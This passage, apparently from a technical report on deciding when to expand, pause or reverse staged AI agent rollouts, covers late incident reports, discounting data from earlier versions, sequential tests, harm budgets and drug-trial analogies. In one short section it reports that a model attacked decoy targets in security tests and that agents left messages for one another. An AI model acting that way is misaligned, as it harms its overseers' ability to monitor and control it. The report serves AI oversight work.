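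The new version needs about 150,000 effective tasks without a report to bring the upper bound down to 20 if we ignore the old version's data, or about 69,000 if we give those data a tenth of their full weight.

### Choosing the weight and defending it

Reznik (2026), in *The Optimal Discounting Parameter of the Power Prior under Predictive Log-Loss*, derived a formula for the weight that gives the best predictions of new data. The ideal weight depends on how much old data there is and how far apart the old and new systems are. For rare incidents it becomes

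*w* = 1 ÷ (1 + 2*E* × [*r*<sub>new</sub> − *r*<sub>old</sub> + *r*<sub>old</sub> × ln(*r*<sub>old</sub>/*r*<sub>new</sub>)])

where *E* is the old effective exposure in millions of tasks and the rates are per million. The expression in square brackets measures the difference between the versions and is zero when their rates are equal. In the invented case, with an old rate of 2 per million, it gives these weights.

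| If the new version's true rate were | Best weight | Upper bound at that weight |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 6 |
| 4 | 0.45 | 9 |
| 10 | 0.09 | 23 |
| 20 | 0.04 | 36 |

The value of old data is also limited, no matter how much there is. If the old rate were 2 and the new rate 10, a billion old tasks would be worth no more than about 105,000 new ones. Reznik shows that giving a large, mismatched data set full weight is far worse than ignoring it.

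The formula alone can't determine the weight, because it requires the new version's rate, which the developer is trying to find. The version passes the gate only with a weight of at least 0.12, and the formula gives a weight that high only if the new rate is below about 8.5 per million. The developer would therefore have to believe that the version is well within the limit before the old data could help to show it. The formula also assumes much more information than two incidents provide, and it is designed for accurate prediction, whereas a gate should guard more against expanding a dangerous system than against delaying a safe one.

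Past updates are a better basis for the weight. A weight near a half is defensible if earlier updates typically doubled or halved the rate, but a tenth is safer if some changed it fivefold. *From priors to performance* (2026), an overview of these methods, describes giving each old data set its own weight, so a developer could count the last version at a half and the one before at a tenth. The developer should fix the weights before it sees any data on the new version, and report the weight at which the verdict would change. If that weight is 0.12, for example, a reviewer can judge whether the old data should count for more or less than that without redoing the calculation.

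Several methods set the weight on the old data by comparing them with the new data. *Optimal Priors for the Discounting Parameter of the Normalized Power Prior* (2023) lists some that raise the weight when the two sets are similar. This works badly early in a rollout because zero reports from 50,000 tasks are consistent with a wide range of incident rates. A related approach treats the weight as unknown and estimates it along with the incident rate. *Normalized power priors always discount historical data* (2022) found that this approach never gives the old data full weight, even when the two sets match.

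Even a developer who is confident that an update is an improvement may have little assurance that its failure rate is low. Littlewood, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *On Reliability Assessment When a Software-based System Is Replaced*, considered an old system whose failure rate is known exactly. If it fails on two in a million tasks and the developer is 99% sure that the new system is no worse, the new system's expected failure rate could still be as high as about one in 100 tasks, because the remaining 1% leaves open the possibility that it fails on every task.

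Littlewood and colleagues also found that even a developer that is certain the new software is better will be too optimistic if it uses its beliefs about the old version as the starting point for the new one. Suppose the developer thinks the old rate was equally likely to be 5 or 400 per million. If the old rate was 400, the new version might have reduced it only to 30. After 50,000 effective tasks without a report, a rate of 400 is practically impossible, but a rate of 30 still has a 22% probability. A developer that started from its old beliefs would conclude that the rate had almost no chance of exceeding the limit of 20.

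Conservative methods use the least favourable set of beliefs consistent with what the assessor is prepared to claim. In an example by Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues, a car moves from winter to summer driving, and the assessor is 90% confident that summer is no worse. A record of 1,000 failure-free winter driving scenarios then replaces about 120 summer ones, and adding more winter data eventually stops helping. The car itself does not change in this example, and the study leaves software updates for future work. The earlier *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) considers a new version whose predecessor had driven 69 million miles without a fatality. When the assessor was 80% confident that the new version was safer, it still needed significantly more testing. At 99% confidence, it needed none if the old version's mileage fell within a certain range.

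### Recording versions and keeping a comparison group

Developers can account for these changes only if each incident report records the exact model version, safeguards, tools and type of user involved. The report should describe the system as it was at the time of the incident. Staff often fill in the form weeks later, when a newer version is live, so a field that defaults to the current version will record the wrong one. The developer also has to count tasks in the same categories to calculate an incident rate for each.

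A comparison group gives more direct evidence. The developer randomly assigns some tasks to the old version and the rest to the new one during the same weeks, then compares

(new reports ÷ new tasks) ÷ (old reports ÷ old tasks)

If incidents take equally long to report for both versions, the same fraction of each version's incidents will be missing from the data. The developer can then tell whether the new version is worse without knowing that fraction, but needs to know it to tell whether either version is under the limit. Comparing the versions also helps explain a change in incident rates. If both rates rise together, the cause is probably a change in the users, the attackers or the reporting system.

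Small comparison groups are poor at detecting changes in rare incidents. If 10% of tasks go to the old version and it is just as dangerous as the new one, there is a 28% chance that the first 12 reports will all come from the new version. The chance that every report comes from the new version falls below 5% only after 29 reports, compared with five under an equal split. A small group is more useful for common signals such as monitor alerts, if the monitor works equally well on both versions.

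Customers who choose to stay on an old version may be more cautious or do different work than those who update, so comparing the two groups is not a substitute for random assignment. Keeping a comparison group is also hard to justify if the update fixes a serious known harm.

Without a comparison group, the developer can test whether the rate changed when the system did. Suppose the developer in the main invented example added a new tool at the start of week 4, and by the end of that week had 16 reports from weeks 1 to 3 and 8 from week 4. Week 4 has 80,000 of the 470,000 effective tasks, or 17%, so at a constant rate it should have about four of the 24 reports. It would have eight or more only about 4% of the time. This is good evidence that something changed, though the change could be in reporting speed rather than the incident rate.

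Abraham and colleagues tried to detect such changes automatically. For incidents involving deepfakes (realistic fake images, video or audio), they used an algorithm that splits a series into segments with different average levels and trends. For self-driving cars, they used a model that assumes the risk moves between several hidden states. They judged these methods inadequate for determining risk on their own and recommended that a panel of experts interpret the results. Their self-driving data had no incidents in 57% of months, and a single developer's data on serious harms could easily be as sparse.

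### Should the count restart at every update?

Restarting means giving the old version's data zero weight. The case for it is strongest for machine-learned systems. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) argues that data from earlier versions probably can't support a reliability claim for machine-learned software, because nobody can explain the models well enough to show what has stayed the same. A fixed rule of restarting also prevents a team under pressure from choosing a convenient weight.

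In *Certified Adaptive Refresh*, Dubey and Huo (2026) simulated a question-answering service that returns several candidate answers and should omit the correct one no more than 10% of the time. When they swapped in a smaller model but kept a threshold set using the old model's scores, the service omitted the correct answer 15.4% of the time. Resetting the threshold with fresh data reduced that to 8.9%.

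The case against restarting is that a developer who updates often may never collect enough evidence. If the developer in the invented example stayed at 100,000 tasks a week and updated the agent every week, the current version would never accumulate more than 10,000 effective tasks, but it would need 150,000 to pass with no reported incidents.

Restarting also gives the developer repeated chances to pass. If each of 14 versions had a true rate exactly at the limit and a 5% chance of passing by luck, the chance that at least one passed would be about 51%. Dubey and Huo avoid this by sharing one allowance for error across all updates instead of granting the full allowance each time.

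Late reports can also go uncounted. If the count restarts every seven weeks and reports arrive six weeks late on average, most incidents will be reported after their version has been replaced and won't count towards any gate. A developer could then have a dangerous product for a year without its official count showing it.

Europe's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* allows some evidence to carry over between models. Developers can skip independent outside evaluation if they show that a model is "similarly safe" to one that already complies. The *Overview of the Code of Practice* from artificialintelligenceact.eu describes a similar exemption from publishing summaries of safety documents. Similarity is judged partly by benchmark performance, which provides little information about harms that occur 20 times in a million tasks.

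A reasonable compromise is to restart the count that permits expansion, or heavily discount the old data, while keeping a separate alarm running across all versions. Dubey and Huo built such an alarm. Its evidence total rises when the service makes more errors than the limit for its current version, falls when it makes fewer, and carries over through updates. In their simulations, which used multiple-choice questions with answers known immediately, it went off in all 210 runs with a harmful change and in none of the 222 runs where the change was harmless or absent. Their guarantee for late answers holds only if the system stays the same and delays are unrelated to whether an error occurred, so it doesn't cover a rollout with both slow reports and frequent updates.

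## Deciding whether to expand while reports are still pending

A developer deciding whether to expand a rollout has only part of the evidence, even after correcting its incident rate for reporting delay. It can wait for the remaining reports or use a decision rule that accounts for the missing evidence.

### A fixed waiting period

The simplest rule is to keep the system at one stage until most reports have arrived. The completeness schedule shows how long that takes. In the invented example, 90% of a week's incidents are in the data three weeks after the week ends, so a developer that wants 90% completeness waits three weeks. If delays are exponentially distributed, reaching 90% takes about 2.3 times the average delay. With an average delay of six weeks, that is about 14 weeks, and developers often replace a model sooner.

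Waiting longer doesn't make up for too few tasks. Suppose the developer counts only the 100,000 tasks from week 1. Four weeks later it has every report, but even if there are none, it can rule out only rates above 30 per million with 95% confidence, and the limit is 20. Ruling out rates above the limit takes about 150,000 effective tasks with no reports, so the developer has to choose the volume and the wait together. A week of 200,000 tasks reaches that number at 75% completeness, after three weeks. A week of 400,000 tasks reaches it at 37.5% completeness, after one week, but at the true rate of 40 per million it causes 16 incidents instead of 8.

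If reviewers fall behind, a fixed waiting period can end before they have finished reviewing the stage's suspected incidents. It is safer to wait until they have reviewed them all, and to keep a minimum number of days so that incidents nobody has noticed yet have time to be reported.

### Waits and stages at AI developers

Anthropic's 14-day wait before it uses a new model for research on future models has a different purpose. According to Reuters, it is meant to slow recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build more capable successors. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) presents the wait as an experiment and a first small step. Reuters adds that Amodei recommends 60 to 90 days and that Anthropic may lengthen its own wait. *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström, 2026) calls 14 days hopelessly inadequate because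 it barely slows AI development, not because it yields too little data.

Fourteen days would also be a short time for collecting incident reports. If people use a model steadily, and reporting delays are exponentially distributed with an average of six weeks, about 15% of the incidents that have occurred by day 14 will be in the data. The share rises to 47% by day 60 and 59% by day 90.

CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026) quotes Amodei as saying that Anthropic's pause on releasing new frontier models to the public lasts until the company can improve its misuse classifiers, the automated filters that detect harmful requests. This condition concerns a safeguard, not the rate of incidents.

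OpenAI announced on 1 September that GPT-6 Astra had reached its "critical" level of cybersecurity capability and began the release two days later, with paying customers due to follow within days. According to Semafor's *OpenAI begins phased rollout of GPT-6 Astra model* (2026), businesses went first so that they could fix vulnerabilities. A stage of a few days may give defenders a useful head start, but it provides almost no incident data. With the same six-week average delay, only 7% of first-day incidents would be reported within three days.

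OpenAI based its decision mainly on tests. Astra refused 91.5% of the requests in a set of cybersecurity jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. In simulated security exercises containing decoy targets, Sol tried to attack the decoys in 56% of runs and Astra in none. The announcement gives no incident rate that Astra had to stay below before access widened, and the press accounts of Anthropic's pause mention none either. Either company may still have an undisclosed numerical gate like the one in the invented example.

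### When there are no reports yet

A new system may reach its first gates without a single report. If its true rate is *r* incidents per million tasks and its effective exposure is *E* million tasks, the probability of having no reports is

exp(−*rE*)

The probability of receiving no reports falls to 5% when *rE* is about 3. A developer with no reports can therefore rule out rates above 3/*E* with 95% confidence, which medical statisticians call the rule of three. *E* has to be the effective exposure, so the developer in the invented example learns very little from a first week without reports.

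The table compares the planned rollout, which doubles every week, with one that stays at 100,000 tasks a week. It assumes that no reports have arrived.

| End of week | Tasks so far, doubling | Effective tasks | Upper bound, per million | Tasks so far, holding | Effective tasks | Upper bound, per million |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100,000 | 10,000 | 300 | 100,000 | 10,000 | 300 |
| 2 | 300,000 | 60,000 | 50 | 200,000 | 50,000 | 60 |
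| 3 | 700,000 | 190,000 | 16 | 300,000 | 120,000 | 25 |
| 4 | 1,500,000 | 470,000 | 6 | 400,000 | 210,000 | 14 |

With weekly doubling, the upper bound drops below the limit of 20 after three weeks and 700,000 tasks. Holding at 100,000 tasks a week takes four weeks and 400,000 tasks. At the true rate of 40 per million, the doubling rollout causes an average of 28 incidents before the developer can make this decision, and the steady one causes 16. Doubling therefore saves one week but causes 12 more incidents on average. It also requires the developer to expand twice before the evidence supports it, since the bound is still 300 at the end of week 1 and 50 at the end of week 2.

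An agent as dangerous as the one in the example has about a 1 in 2,000 chance of passing by luck, with no reports at the end of week 3 of the doubling rollout. This assumes the completeness schedule is still accurate. If the review queue has slowed and every report now arrives a week late, the effective exposure is 60,000 instead of 190,000, and the chance of no reports rises to 1 in 11. A developer using the old schedule would still calculate an upper bound of 16.

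The rule also often blocks good systems. An agent with a true rate of 5 per million, a quarter of the limit, has only a 35% chance of reaching the end of week 4 without a report if the developer holds at 100,000 tasks a week. The developer can raise a good agent's chance of passing by allowing some reports in exchange for more exposure. Allowing one report requires about 237,000 effective tasks, allowing two requires 315,000, and allowing three requires 388,000. Six weeks at 100,000 tasks a week gives 410,000 effective tasks, so the developer can accept up to three reports. The good agent then has an 85% chance of passing, while an agent exactly at the limit has a 4% chance.

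If each stage brings in new kinds of users, a developer may want to judge each stage only on its own data. With no reports, the stages would take four weeks at 100,000 tasks a week, three at 200,000 and two at 400,000. The rollout would reach 800,000 tasks a week in week 10 instead of week 4.

### A limit on the probability of exceeding the limit

A Bayesian gate allows expansion only if the probability that the true incident rate exceeds the limit is small, such as 5%. The developer expresses its initial expectation as if it had already seen *a* incidents in *b* million tasks. These numbers can come from tests or from a discounted record of the previous version. After *k* reports over *E* million effective tasks, the updated distribution for the incident rate per million tasks is a gamma distribution with shape *a* + *k* and rate parameter *b* + *E*.

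If the developer starts with a prior equivalent to 2 incidents in 100,000 tasks, the probability that the rate exceeds 20 per million is 41% before the rollout begins. With weekly doubling and no reports, it falls to 35% at the end of week 1, 17% at the end of week 2 and 2% at the end of week 3, when the agent passes. A single report by the end of week 3 would raise that week's probability to 7%, and the agent would fail. At the end of week 4, the agent can pass with up to four reports. With 19 reports, the average for the agent in the example, the probability of exceeding the limit is 99%.

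The rule of three is the special case in which the developer treats every rate as equally plausible beforehand.

The starting assumption about the incident rate can decide the result before the rollout begins. If that assumption is equivalent to 1 incident in 200,000 tasks, the estimated probability that the agent's rate is over the limit is less than 2% before any data arrives, so the agent passes on the first day. The developer should confirm that the agent fails the gate when the starting assumption is the only input.

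A Bayesian gate can also allow for doubt about the completeness schedule, which is assumed known in the rule of three. Suppose the developer initially saw a 10% chance that the review queue was delaying every report by a week, and no reports have arrived by the end of week 3. Having no reports is more likely if they are late, so this chance rises to 27%. The overall probability that the rate exceeds the limit is then 6% instead of 2%, so the agent fails the gate and the rollout waits another week. If the developer had initially thought the late schedule as likely as the original one, the probability would be 14%.

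### What drug trials do about late side effects

Doctors face a similar decision in the first trials of a new drug. They raise the dose in steps to find the highest one at which the risk of a serious side effect stays near a target, often about 25%. A side effect may take months to appear, while new patients are ready to join now. In the traditional design, doctors treat three patients at one dose, wait until the observation period has ended for all of them, and then decide on the next dose. This fixed waiting period can make a trial very slow.

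*Sequential Designs for Phase I Clinical Trials with Late-Onset Toxicities* (Cheung and Chappell, 2000) introduces the time-to-event continual reassessment method, which counts patients before their observation period ends. It adds a weight for each patient to an older method that fits a curve of risk against dose, updates the curve after every patient, and gives the next patient the dose whose estimated risk is closest to the target.

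1. A patient who has had a serious side effect counts fully.
2. A patient without one counts in proportion to the time observed so far. After two months of a six-month period, the weight is a third.
3. If the risk at the patient's dose is *p* and the weight is *w*, the probability of seeing no side effect yet is 1 − *wp*.
4. The method multiplies these probabilities across patients, updates the curve and chooses the next dose.

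If six patients have been observed for one, two, three, four, five and six months without side effects, they count as 3.5 patients.

The weights serve the same purpose as completeness. When *p* is very small, 1 − *wp* is almost equal to exp(−*wp*), so the product over all patients is approximately exp(−*p* × sum of the weights). This is the previous section's formula for the probability of no reports, with the sum of the weights as the effective exposure. A developer that divides reports by effective exposure is already using the rare-event version of this method.

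The simple weights are correct only if side effects are equally likely at any time during the observation period. If half of them occurred in the last month of a six-month period, a patient observed for five months would get a weight of five-sixths instead of the correct one-half. A developer can set better weights by measuring how quickly older incidents were reported, provided the delays haven't changed.

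A higher dose in a clinical trial increases the risk to each patient, but expanding a rollout to more tasks doesn't make each task riskier unless the users or the system also change. An agent's permissions are more like doses, because the risk per task probably rises as the agent goes from only reading files to editing them and then to spending money. The developer could fit a curve across those permission levels, so that incidents at one level informed its estimate of the risk at the next.

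Weighting alone doesn't prevent a trial from enrolling many patients before the first results arrive. The rolling-six design, which Skolnik and colleagues published in 2008 for cancer trials in children, limits how many patients can be awaiting results by allowing at most six at one dose. If three have completed the observation period without a serious side effect, the next patient can receive a higher dose. If results are pending, or one patient has had a serious side effect, new patients join the same dose until there are six, and then enrolment stops until more results arrive. If two patients have serious side effects, the dose is too high.

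A developer could similarly cap its unseen exposure, the part of its use that reports don't yet cover, calculated as the number of tasks minus the effective exposure. With weekly doubling in the invented example, unseen exposure at the end of each week is 90,000 tasks in week 1, 240,000 in week 2, 510,000 in week 3 and just over a million in week 4. A cap of 300,000 would limit week 3 to about 167,000 tasks instead of 400,000.

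A fixed cap on unseen exposure limits how far any rollout can expand, even a safe one. At a constant volume, unseen exposure settles at 1.9 times the weekly number of tasks, so a cap of 300,000 would never allow more than about 158,000 tasks a week. Capping the number of incidents that the unseen tasks might contain makes more sense, because that number falls as evidence of safety accumulates.

### A budget for harm

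*Balancing Risk and Reward* (Li, Mao and Bojinov, 2023) presents an algorithm of this kind for releasing new software features. Each stage randomly assigns users to the new version or the old one. The harm from the release is the total difference between the results of users on the new version and what their results would have been on the old one. The developer chooses a budget *B*, the most total harm it will accept, and a small probability *δ* of exceeding it.

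The algorithm divides *δ* among the stages. If stage *t* gets a share Δ<sub>*t*</sub>, the shares must satisfy

1 − (1 − Δ<sub>1</sub>)(1 − Δ<sub>2</sub>)…(1 − Δ<sub>*T*</sub>) ≤ *δ*

With ten equal stages and a *δ* of 5%, each stage gets about 0.5%. Before each stage, the algorithm estimates how much of the budget has been used and the likely effect on each new user. It then chooses the largest group for which the probability of exceeding the budget is within that stage's share. If even the smallest group would be too risky, no one gets the new version. The group never exceeds half of the users, because the algorithm is designed to reach the most informative comparison quickly. Full release therefore needs a separate rule.

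Li and colleagues simulated 5,000 releases for each of five patterns of outcome, with a *δ* of 5%. In four of them, the cost exceeded the budget about 1.2% of the time. These four included outcomes that aren't normally distributed, although the algorithm assumes they are. In the fifth pattern, the new version became worse at every stage, and the algorithm failed because it predicted each stage's cost from the earlier ones. An agent that gains new users and tools as it expands could easily follow this pattern.

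In another set of simulations, the new version started out harmful and improved. Releases that saved part of the budget for later stages reached half of the users sooner, because they still had enough budget to expand when the version became good. On a six-stage release at LinkedIn, the algorithm with a rationed budget produced roughly the schedule that LinkedIn's staff had chosen without one. The individual outcomes for that release had to be simulated from group averages.

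The algorithm assumes that all the results of one stage are available before the next one starts. Delayed reports break this assumption, so the estimated incident rate is too low, and incidents that have not yet been reported have already used up some of the budget without being counted.

The invented example shows how much difference this makes. Suppose the developer will accept 30 incidents in total, and a 5% chance of exceeding that at its next decision. It starts by again assuming 2 incidents per 100,000 tasks, and has no reports at the end of week 1. The calculation uses the gamma distribution, which suits rare incidents better than the normal distribution.

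- If the developer treats week 1 as complete, it has 100,000 tasks without an incident, and the budget allows about 1.23 million tasks in week 2. At the true rate, the two weeks would cause about 53 incidents.
- If it allows for delay, it has 10,000 effective tasks, and another 90,000 whose incidents still have to come out of the budget. It can then run about 586,000 tasks in week 2, and the two weeks would cause about 27 incidents.

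Even the smaller figure is nearly three times the planned 200,000. A budget limits the total harm from a decision, but it doesn't require the developer to know that the rate is acceptable. A developer can use a rate limit to decide whether to expand and a budget to decide by how much.

### Checking every week

If the developer checks only once, a 95% upper bound has a 5% chance of passing a system whose true rate is exactly at the limit. The chance is higher if the developer checks every week and expands the first time the bound is below the limit. Suppose the limit and the agent's true rate are both 20 incidents per million tasks, and the developer holds usage at 100,000 tasks a week. If it recalculates the bound each week from all the reports so far, the chance that it has expanded by mistake is about 7% by week 8 and nearly 10% by week 12, and it continues to grow for as long as the developer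 keeps checking.

Repeated checks are less of a problem for a Bayesian gate. If its starting assumption is right, no more than 5% of the agents that pass are over the limit, however often the developer checks, but that share could be higher if the assumption is wrong.

The simplest correction is to divide the 5% among the planned checks. With 12 checks, each gets about 0.4%, and an agent with no reports needs 274,000 effective tasks instead of 150,000. At 100,000 tasks a week, it passes in week 5 instead of week 4.

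If the developer doesn't want to fix the number of checks, it can use a sequential test, which statisticians have had since the 1940s. The developer chooses the rate it expects from a good agent, such as 5 per million, and calculates

evidence = (5/20)<sup>*k*</sup> × exp(15*E*)

where *k* is the number of reports and *E* is the effective exposure in millions of tasks. Effective exposure without reports makes the evidence grow, and each report divides it by four. The developer expands when the evidence reaches 20, which is 1 divided by 5%. An agent whose rate is at or above the limit has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching that level, even if the developer checks every day for a year.

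| Reports so far | Effective tasks needed, one check | Effective tasks needed, any number of checks |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 150,000 | 200,000 |
| 1 | 237,000 | 292,000 |
| 2 | 315,000 | 385,000 |
| 3 | 388,000 | 477,000 |
| 4 | 458,000 | 569,000 |

Unlimited checks add only a modest delay. An agent with a true rate of 5 incidents per million tasks passes after about 370,000 effective tasks on average, which it reaches during week 6 at 100,000 tasks a week. The test assumes that incidents are independent and that the completeness schedule is right. If reports slow down, the developer overestimates *E* and the evidence grows too quickly.

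### Tests that don't need a completeness schedule

Lindon and Kallus (2026), in *Design-Based Anytime-Valid Inference for Randomized Experiments with Delayed Outcomes and Staggered Entry*, avoid this problem by comparing two randomly assigned versions. They reject the step on which effective exposure depends, which is using early users' results to estimate the pending results of later users. They argue that this is unreliable because users who join at different times differ and conditions change. The objection is serious for staged rollouts, which often change their users from one stage to the next.

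The method estimates how many incidents would have been reported by now if every task had gone to the new version, and how many if every task had gone to the old one. It counts incidents that haven't been reported yet as zero. The calculation for each version has three steps.

1. Divide the number of reports by the share of tasks that went to that version. With an even split, each report counts as two.
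2. Calculate *V*, which measures the uncertainty from random assignment. With an even split, it is twice the number of reports.
3. Add and subtract a margin that holds at every moment at once:

margin = √[ ((*Vη*² + 1) ÷ *η*²) × ln((*Vη*² + 1) ÷ *α*²) ]

Here *η* is a constant that the developer fixes beforehand, and *α* is the allowed chance of error. To compare the versions, the developer subtracts one estimate from the other and adds the two margins, each computed with *α*/2.

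Lindon and Kallus prove that the usual approach, a single margin for the difference, doesn't work, which justifies adding the margins even though that seems wasteful. A late incident can appear at different times under the two versions, and the error in the difference then lacks the mathematical property that makes continuous checking safe.

Suppose a developer splits its tasks evenly between the two versions and has 30 reports from the new version and 10 from the old one. Doubling each count to cover all the tasks gives an estimated difference of 40 incidents. With *η*² set to 0.3 and a total error of 5%, the margins add up to just over 40, so the developer can't quite conclude that the new version is worse, though one more report from it would be enough. An ordinary test, run only once, would already have found strong evidence at 30 against 10, because equally safe versions would produce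 a gap that large only about 1 time in 450. The theory behind the margins also relies on large counts, which a small rollout may not have.

In a simulation with 500 users and outcomes that changed over time, Lindon and Kallus redrew the random assignment 200 times. The intervals contained the true difference at all times in 99% of the assignments, against a target of 95%. They also applied the method to a real canary release, in which half of the devices received new software that sometimes ran out of memory and crashed. A device might crash within minutes or after many hours. The method detected the increase in crashes almost immediately.

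The method's result remains valid even if the new version changes how long incidents take to surface, which is an advantage for AI rollouts. The method assumes that tasks are assigned at random and that one task's assignment doesn't affect another's outcome. The second assumption can fail for agents that share a system, since the agents in OpenAI's security tests left messages for one another.

The comparison's main limitation is that it covers only incidents reported so far. If incidents with the new version take longer to find, then for the first few weeks that version will look safer than it is. Lindon and Kallus simulated a similar reversal, in which one version was ahead early and the other was ahead once the slower results arrived. They don't recommend using the method to declare a winner early, and suggest that developers may often need to keep monitoring until every user has been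 observed for a fixed period. Like any comparison with another group, this one also can't show whether the new version's incident rate is within the limit.

Dubey and Huo address repeated checks on a system that also changes. Their method shares one allowance for error across versions of the system. Without it, they calculate, a developer that certified 100 successive versions, each with a 5% chance of error, would have a 99.4% chance of issuing at least one wrong certificate. In their simulations, two classical methods for detecting a change had thresholds set for 5,000 questions, and by 20,000 they had raised false alarms in 19% to 27% of runs. Dubey and Huo's alarm, which allows any number of checks, did so in 3.6%.

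That alarm is designed to avoid stopping a safe system, so a developer shouldn't treat the lack of an alarm as permission to expand. In simulations with an error rate of 12.3% and a limit of 10%, the alarm failed to go off within 5,000 questions in 40% of runs. A gate for expansion needs a test that treats the system as over the limit until there is evidence against that, as the sequential test in the table does.

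## Deciding whether to pause or reverse a rollout

A developer can reasonably accept weaker evidence for stopping a system than for expanding it. If it required equally strong evidence for both, it would keep running every doubtful system. Keeping a dangerous system running lets it harm more people, and the developer learns about most of that harm weeks later. Pausing an acceptable system deprives users of something useful for a while, but the developer can restore it.

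Late reports can only add to the count, so they also make it easier to justify stopping than continuing. If a developer divides its reports by all its tasks and the result is already over the limit, correcting for late reports will raise it further. The developer can therefore pause without a completeness schedule, unless it expects reviewers to withdraw many of the reports. An uncorrected rate under the limit does not justify continuing in the same way, as week 4 of the invented rollout showed.

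### The stopping rule

At the end of each week, the developer can compare the expected harm of running for another week with the cost of pausing for no good reason. Let *p* be the probability that the incident rate is over the limit. *H* is the net harm of one more week if it is, after subtracting the benefit to users, and *C* is the net loss from a one-week pause if it isn't. Pausing is the better choice when

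*p* × *H* > (1 − *p*) × *C*

which is the same as *p* > *C* ÷ (*C* + *H*). If a dangerous week would cost nine times as much as a needless pause, the developer should pause once *p* is above 10%. If the two would cost the same, it should wait until *p* is above 50%.

The table applies this to the invented rollout at the end of week 2, when the developer has 60,000 effective tasks and would have 2.4 reports on average. The calculation starts from an expectation equivalent to 2 incidents in 100,000 tasks, as in the Bayesian gate for expansion.

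| Reports by the end of week 2 | Chance that the rate is over the limit | Pause if *H* is more than |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 17% | 4.8 × *C* |
| 1 | 38% | 1.6 × *C* |
| 2 | 60% | 0.66 × *C* |
| 3 | 78% | 0.28 × *C* |
| 4 | 89% | 0.12 × *C* |

One report is enough to justify a pause if another week of a dangerous rollout would do twice as much harm as a needless pause. The inequality favours stopping on few reports when each incident is severe and users can easily go back to an older version, and waiting when incidents are mild and people depend on the system. It also favours stopping when the rollout is larger, because *H* grows with the number of tasks planned for the coming week. The part of *C* that comes from users' losses grows too, but engineers' time and the effort of relaunching don't grow much.

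If *H* is more than 4.8 times *C*, the developer has expanded the rollout further than its evidence supports. It should stop and return to a smaller stage, even if it has received no reports.

A pause also gives the developer information without putting anyone else at risk, because reports on earlier tasks keep arriving. If the developer switches the agent off at the end of week 4, effective exposure rises from 470,000 to 880,000 tasks over the next week. Suppose the agent's true rate were 10 per million, half the limit, and the developer had five reports at the end of week 4. If it considered every rate equally plausible beforehand, it would put the chance of being over the limit at 9%, too high for a gate that allows at most 5%. After a week's pause it would typically have nine reports and put the chance at 2%, so it could resume. Pausing for more than four weeks gives no more information,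 because every report is in by then.

### The case against stopping early

Pausing a rollout can itself cause serious harm. O'Brien and colleagues warn that shutting down a model can break products other companies have built on it and push customers to competitors, and could cost lives in some industries. They also expect companies to become less willing to withdraw models as more products depend on them. Microsoft withdrew its Tay chatbot after 16 hours and Meta withdrew its Galactica model after three days, before many products depended on either.

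Pausing is also costly for the developer. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* quotes an essay in which Amodei describes "costly delays" from Anthropic's own holds in November 2026. According to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*, he argued in the same essay that halting all AI development would be "infeasible and undesirable", partly because people would lose its benefits. Lost benefits count against pausing a single product too, though his argument was about the whole field.

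Frequent false alarms also lead people to ignore the gate. Suppose 5 of every 100 rollouts are dangerous, and a stopping rule catches all of them but also stops a fifth of the acceptable ones. It would stop 24 rollouts, 19 of them needlessly. Staff who have seen four out of five pauses turn out to be unnecessary will look for reasons to override the next one. If the rule stopped only 5% of the acceptable rollouts, about half of its pauses would be justified.

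A developer can limit false alarms with a sequential test like the one for expansion, but with the roles reversed. To compare a rate of 40 per million with the limit of 20, it calculates

evidence for stopping = 2<sup>*k*</sup> × exp(−20*E*)

where *k* is the number of reports and *E* is the effective exposure in millions of tasks. If the developer pauses when the result reaches 20, a system at or under the limit has at most a 5% chance of ever triggering a pause, however often the developer checks. If it pauses at 5, that chance is at most 20%.

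| End of week | Average reports at the true rate | Reports needed to pause (5% false alarms) | Reports needed to pause (20% false alarms) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.4 | 5 | 3 |
| 2 | 2.4 | 7 | 5 |
| 3 | 7.6 | 10 | 8 |
| 4 | 18.8 | 18 | 16 |

The looser test has about an even chance of stopping the dangerous agent by the end of week 3, and the stricter one has about one chance in four. If the test misses the agent at that point, the agent performs another 800,000 tasks, with 32 more incidents on average. A developer that has had too many false alarms should weigh those extra incidents before tightening its rule. Both tests, like the test for expansion, assume that incidents are independent, so several failures from one bug could trigger a false alarm.

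If a pause turns out to be unnecessary, restricting the system will have done less harm than shutting it down. Cutting the invented agent from 800,000 to 100,000 tasks a week would reduce the expected incidents from 32 a week to 4 and leave the most important users with access. O'Brien and colleagues describe a hypothetical company that finds people misusing its model and brings back an hourly limit on prompts, but exempts a pre-arranged list of emergency services and other safety-critical customers. They also suggest agreeing on fallback systems with customers in advance. They think automatic triggers are useful when failures happen quickly or when a company might not honour its own thresholds, and human decisions are useful when the thresholds miss a problem. If a developer waits too long, a regulator may decide for it, as California did when it suspended the permits of the self-driving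 car company Cruise in 2023.

### Reports that arrive after the halt

Suppose the developer in the invented example switches the agent off completely at the end of week 4. Reports continue for another four weeks.

| Week | Tasks | Average new reports | Average reports so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100,000 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| 2 | 200,000 | 2.0 | 2.4 |
| 3 | 400,000 | 5.2 | 7.6 |
| 4 | 800,000 | 11.2 | 18.8 |
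| 5 | 0 | 16.4 | 35.2 |
| 6 | 0 | 13.6 | 48.8 |
| 7 | 0 | 8.0 | 56.8 |
| 8 | 0 | 3.2 | 60.0 |

New reports rise by almost half in week 5, when the agent isn't running, and 41 of the 60 incidents reach the data after the halt. A manager who watches only the weekly count could conclude that the pause had failed. To check whether it did, the developer should sort the reports by the date each incident occurred. If they all date from week 4 or earlier, the pause worked, and it prevented about 32 incidents in week 5 alone. An incident dated week 5 or later would be a real warning, because a customer might still have access or a process that the agent started might still be running.

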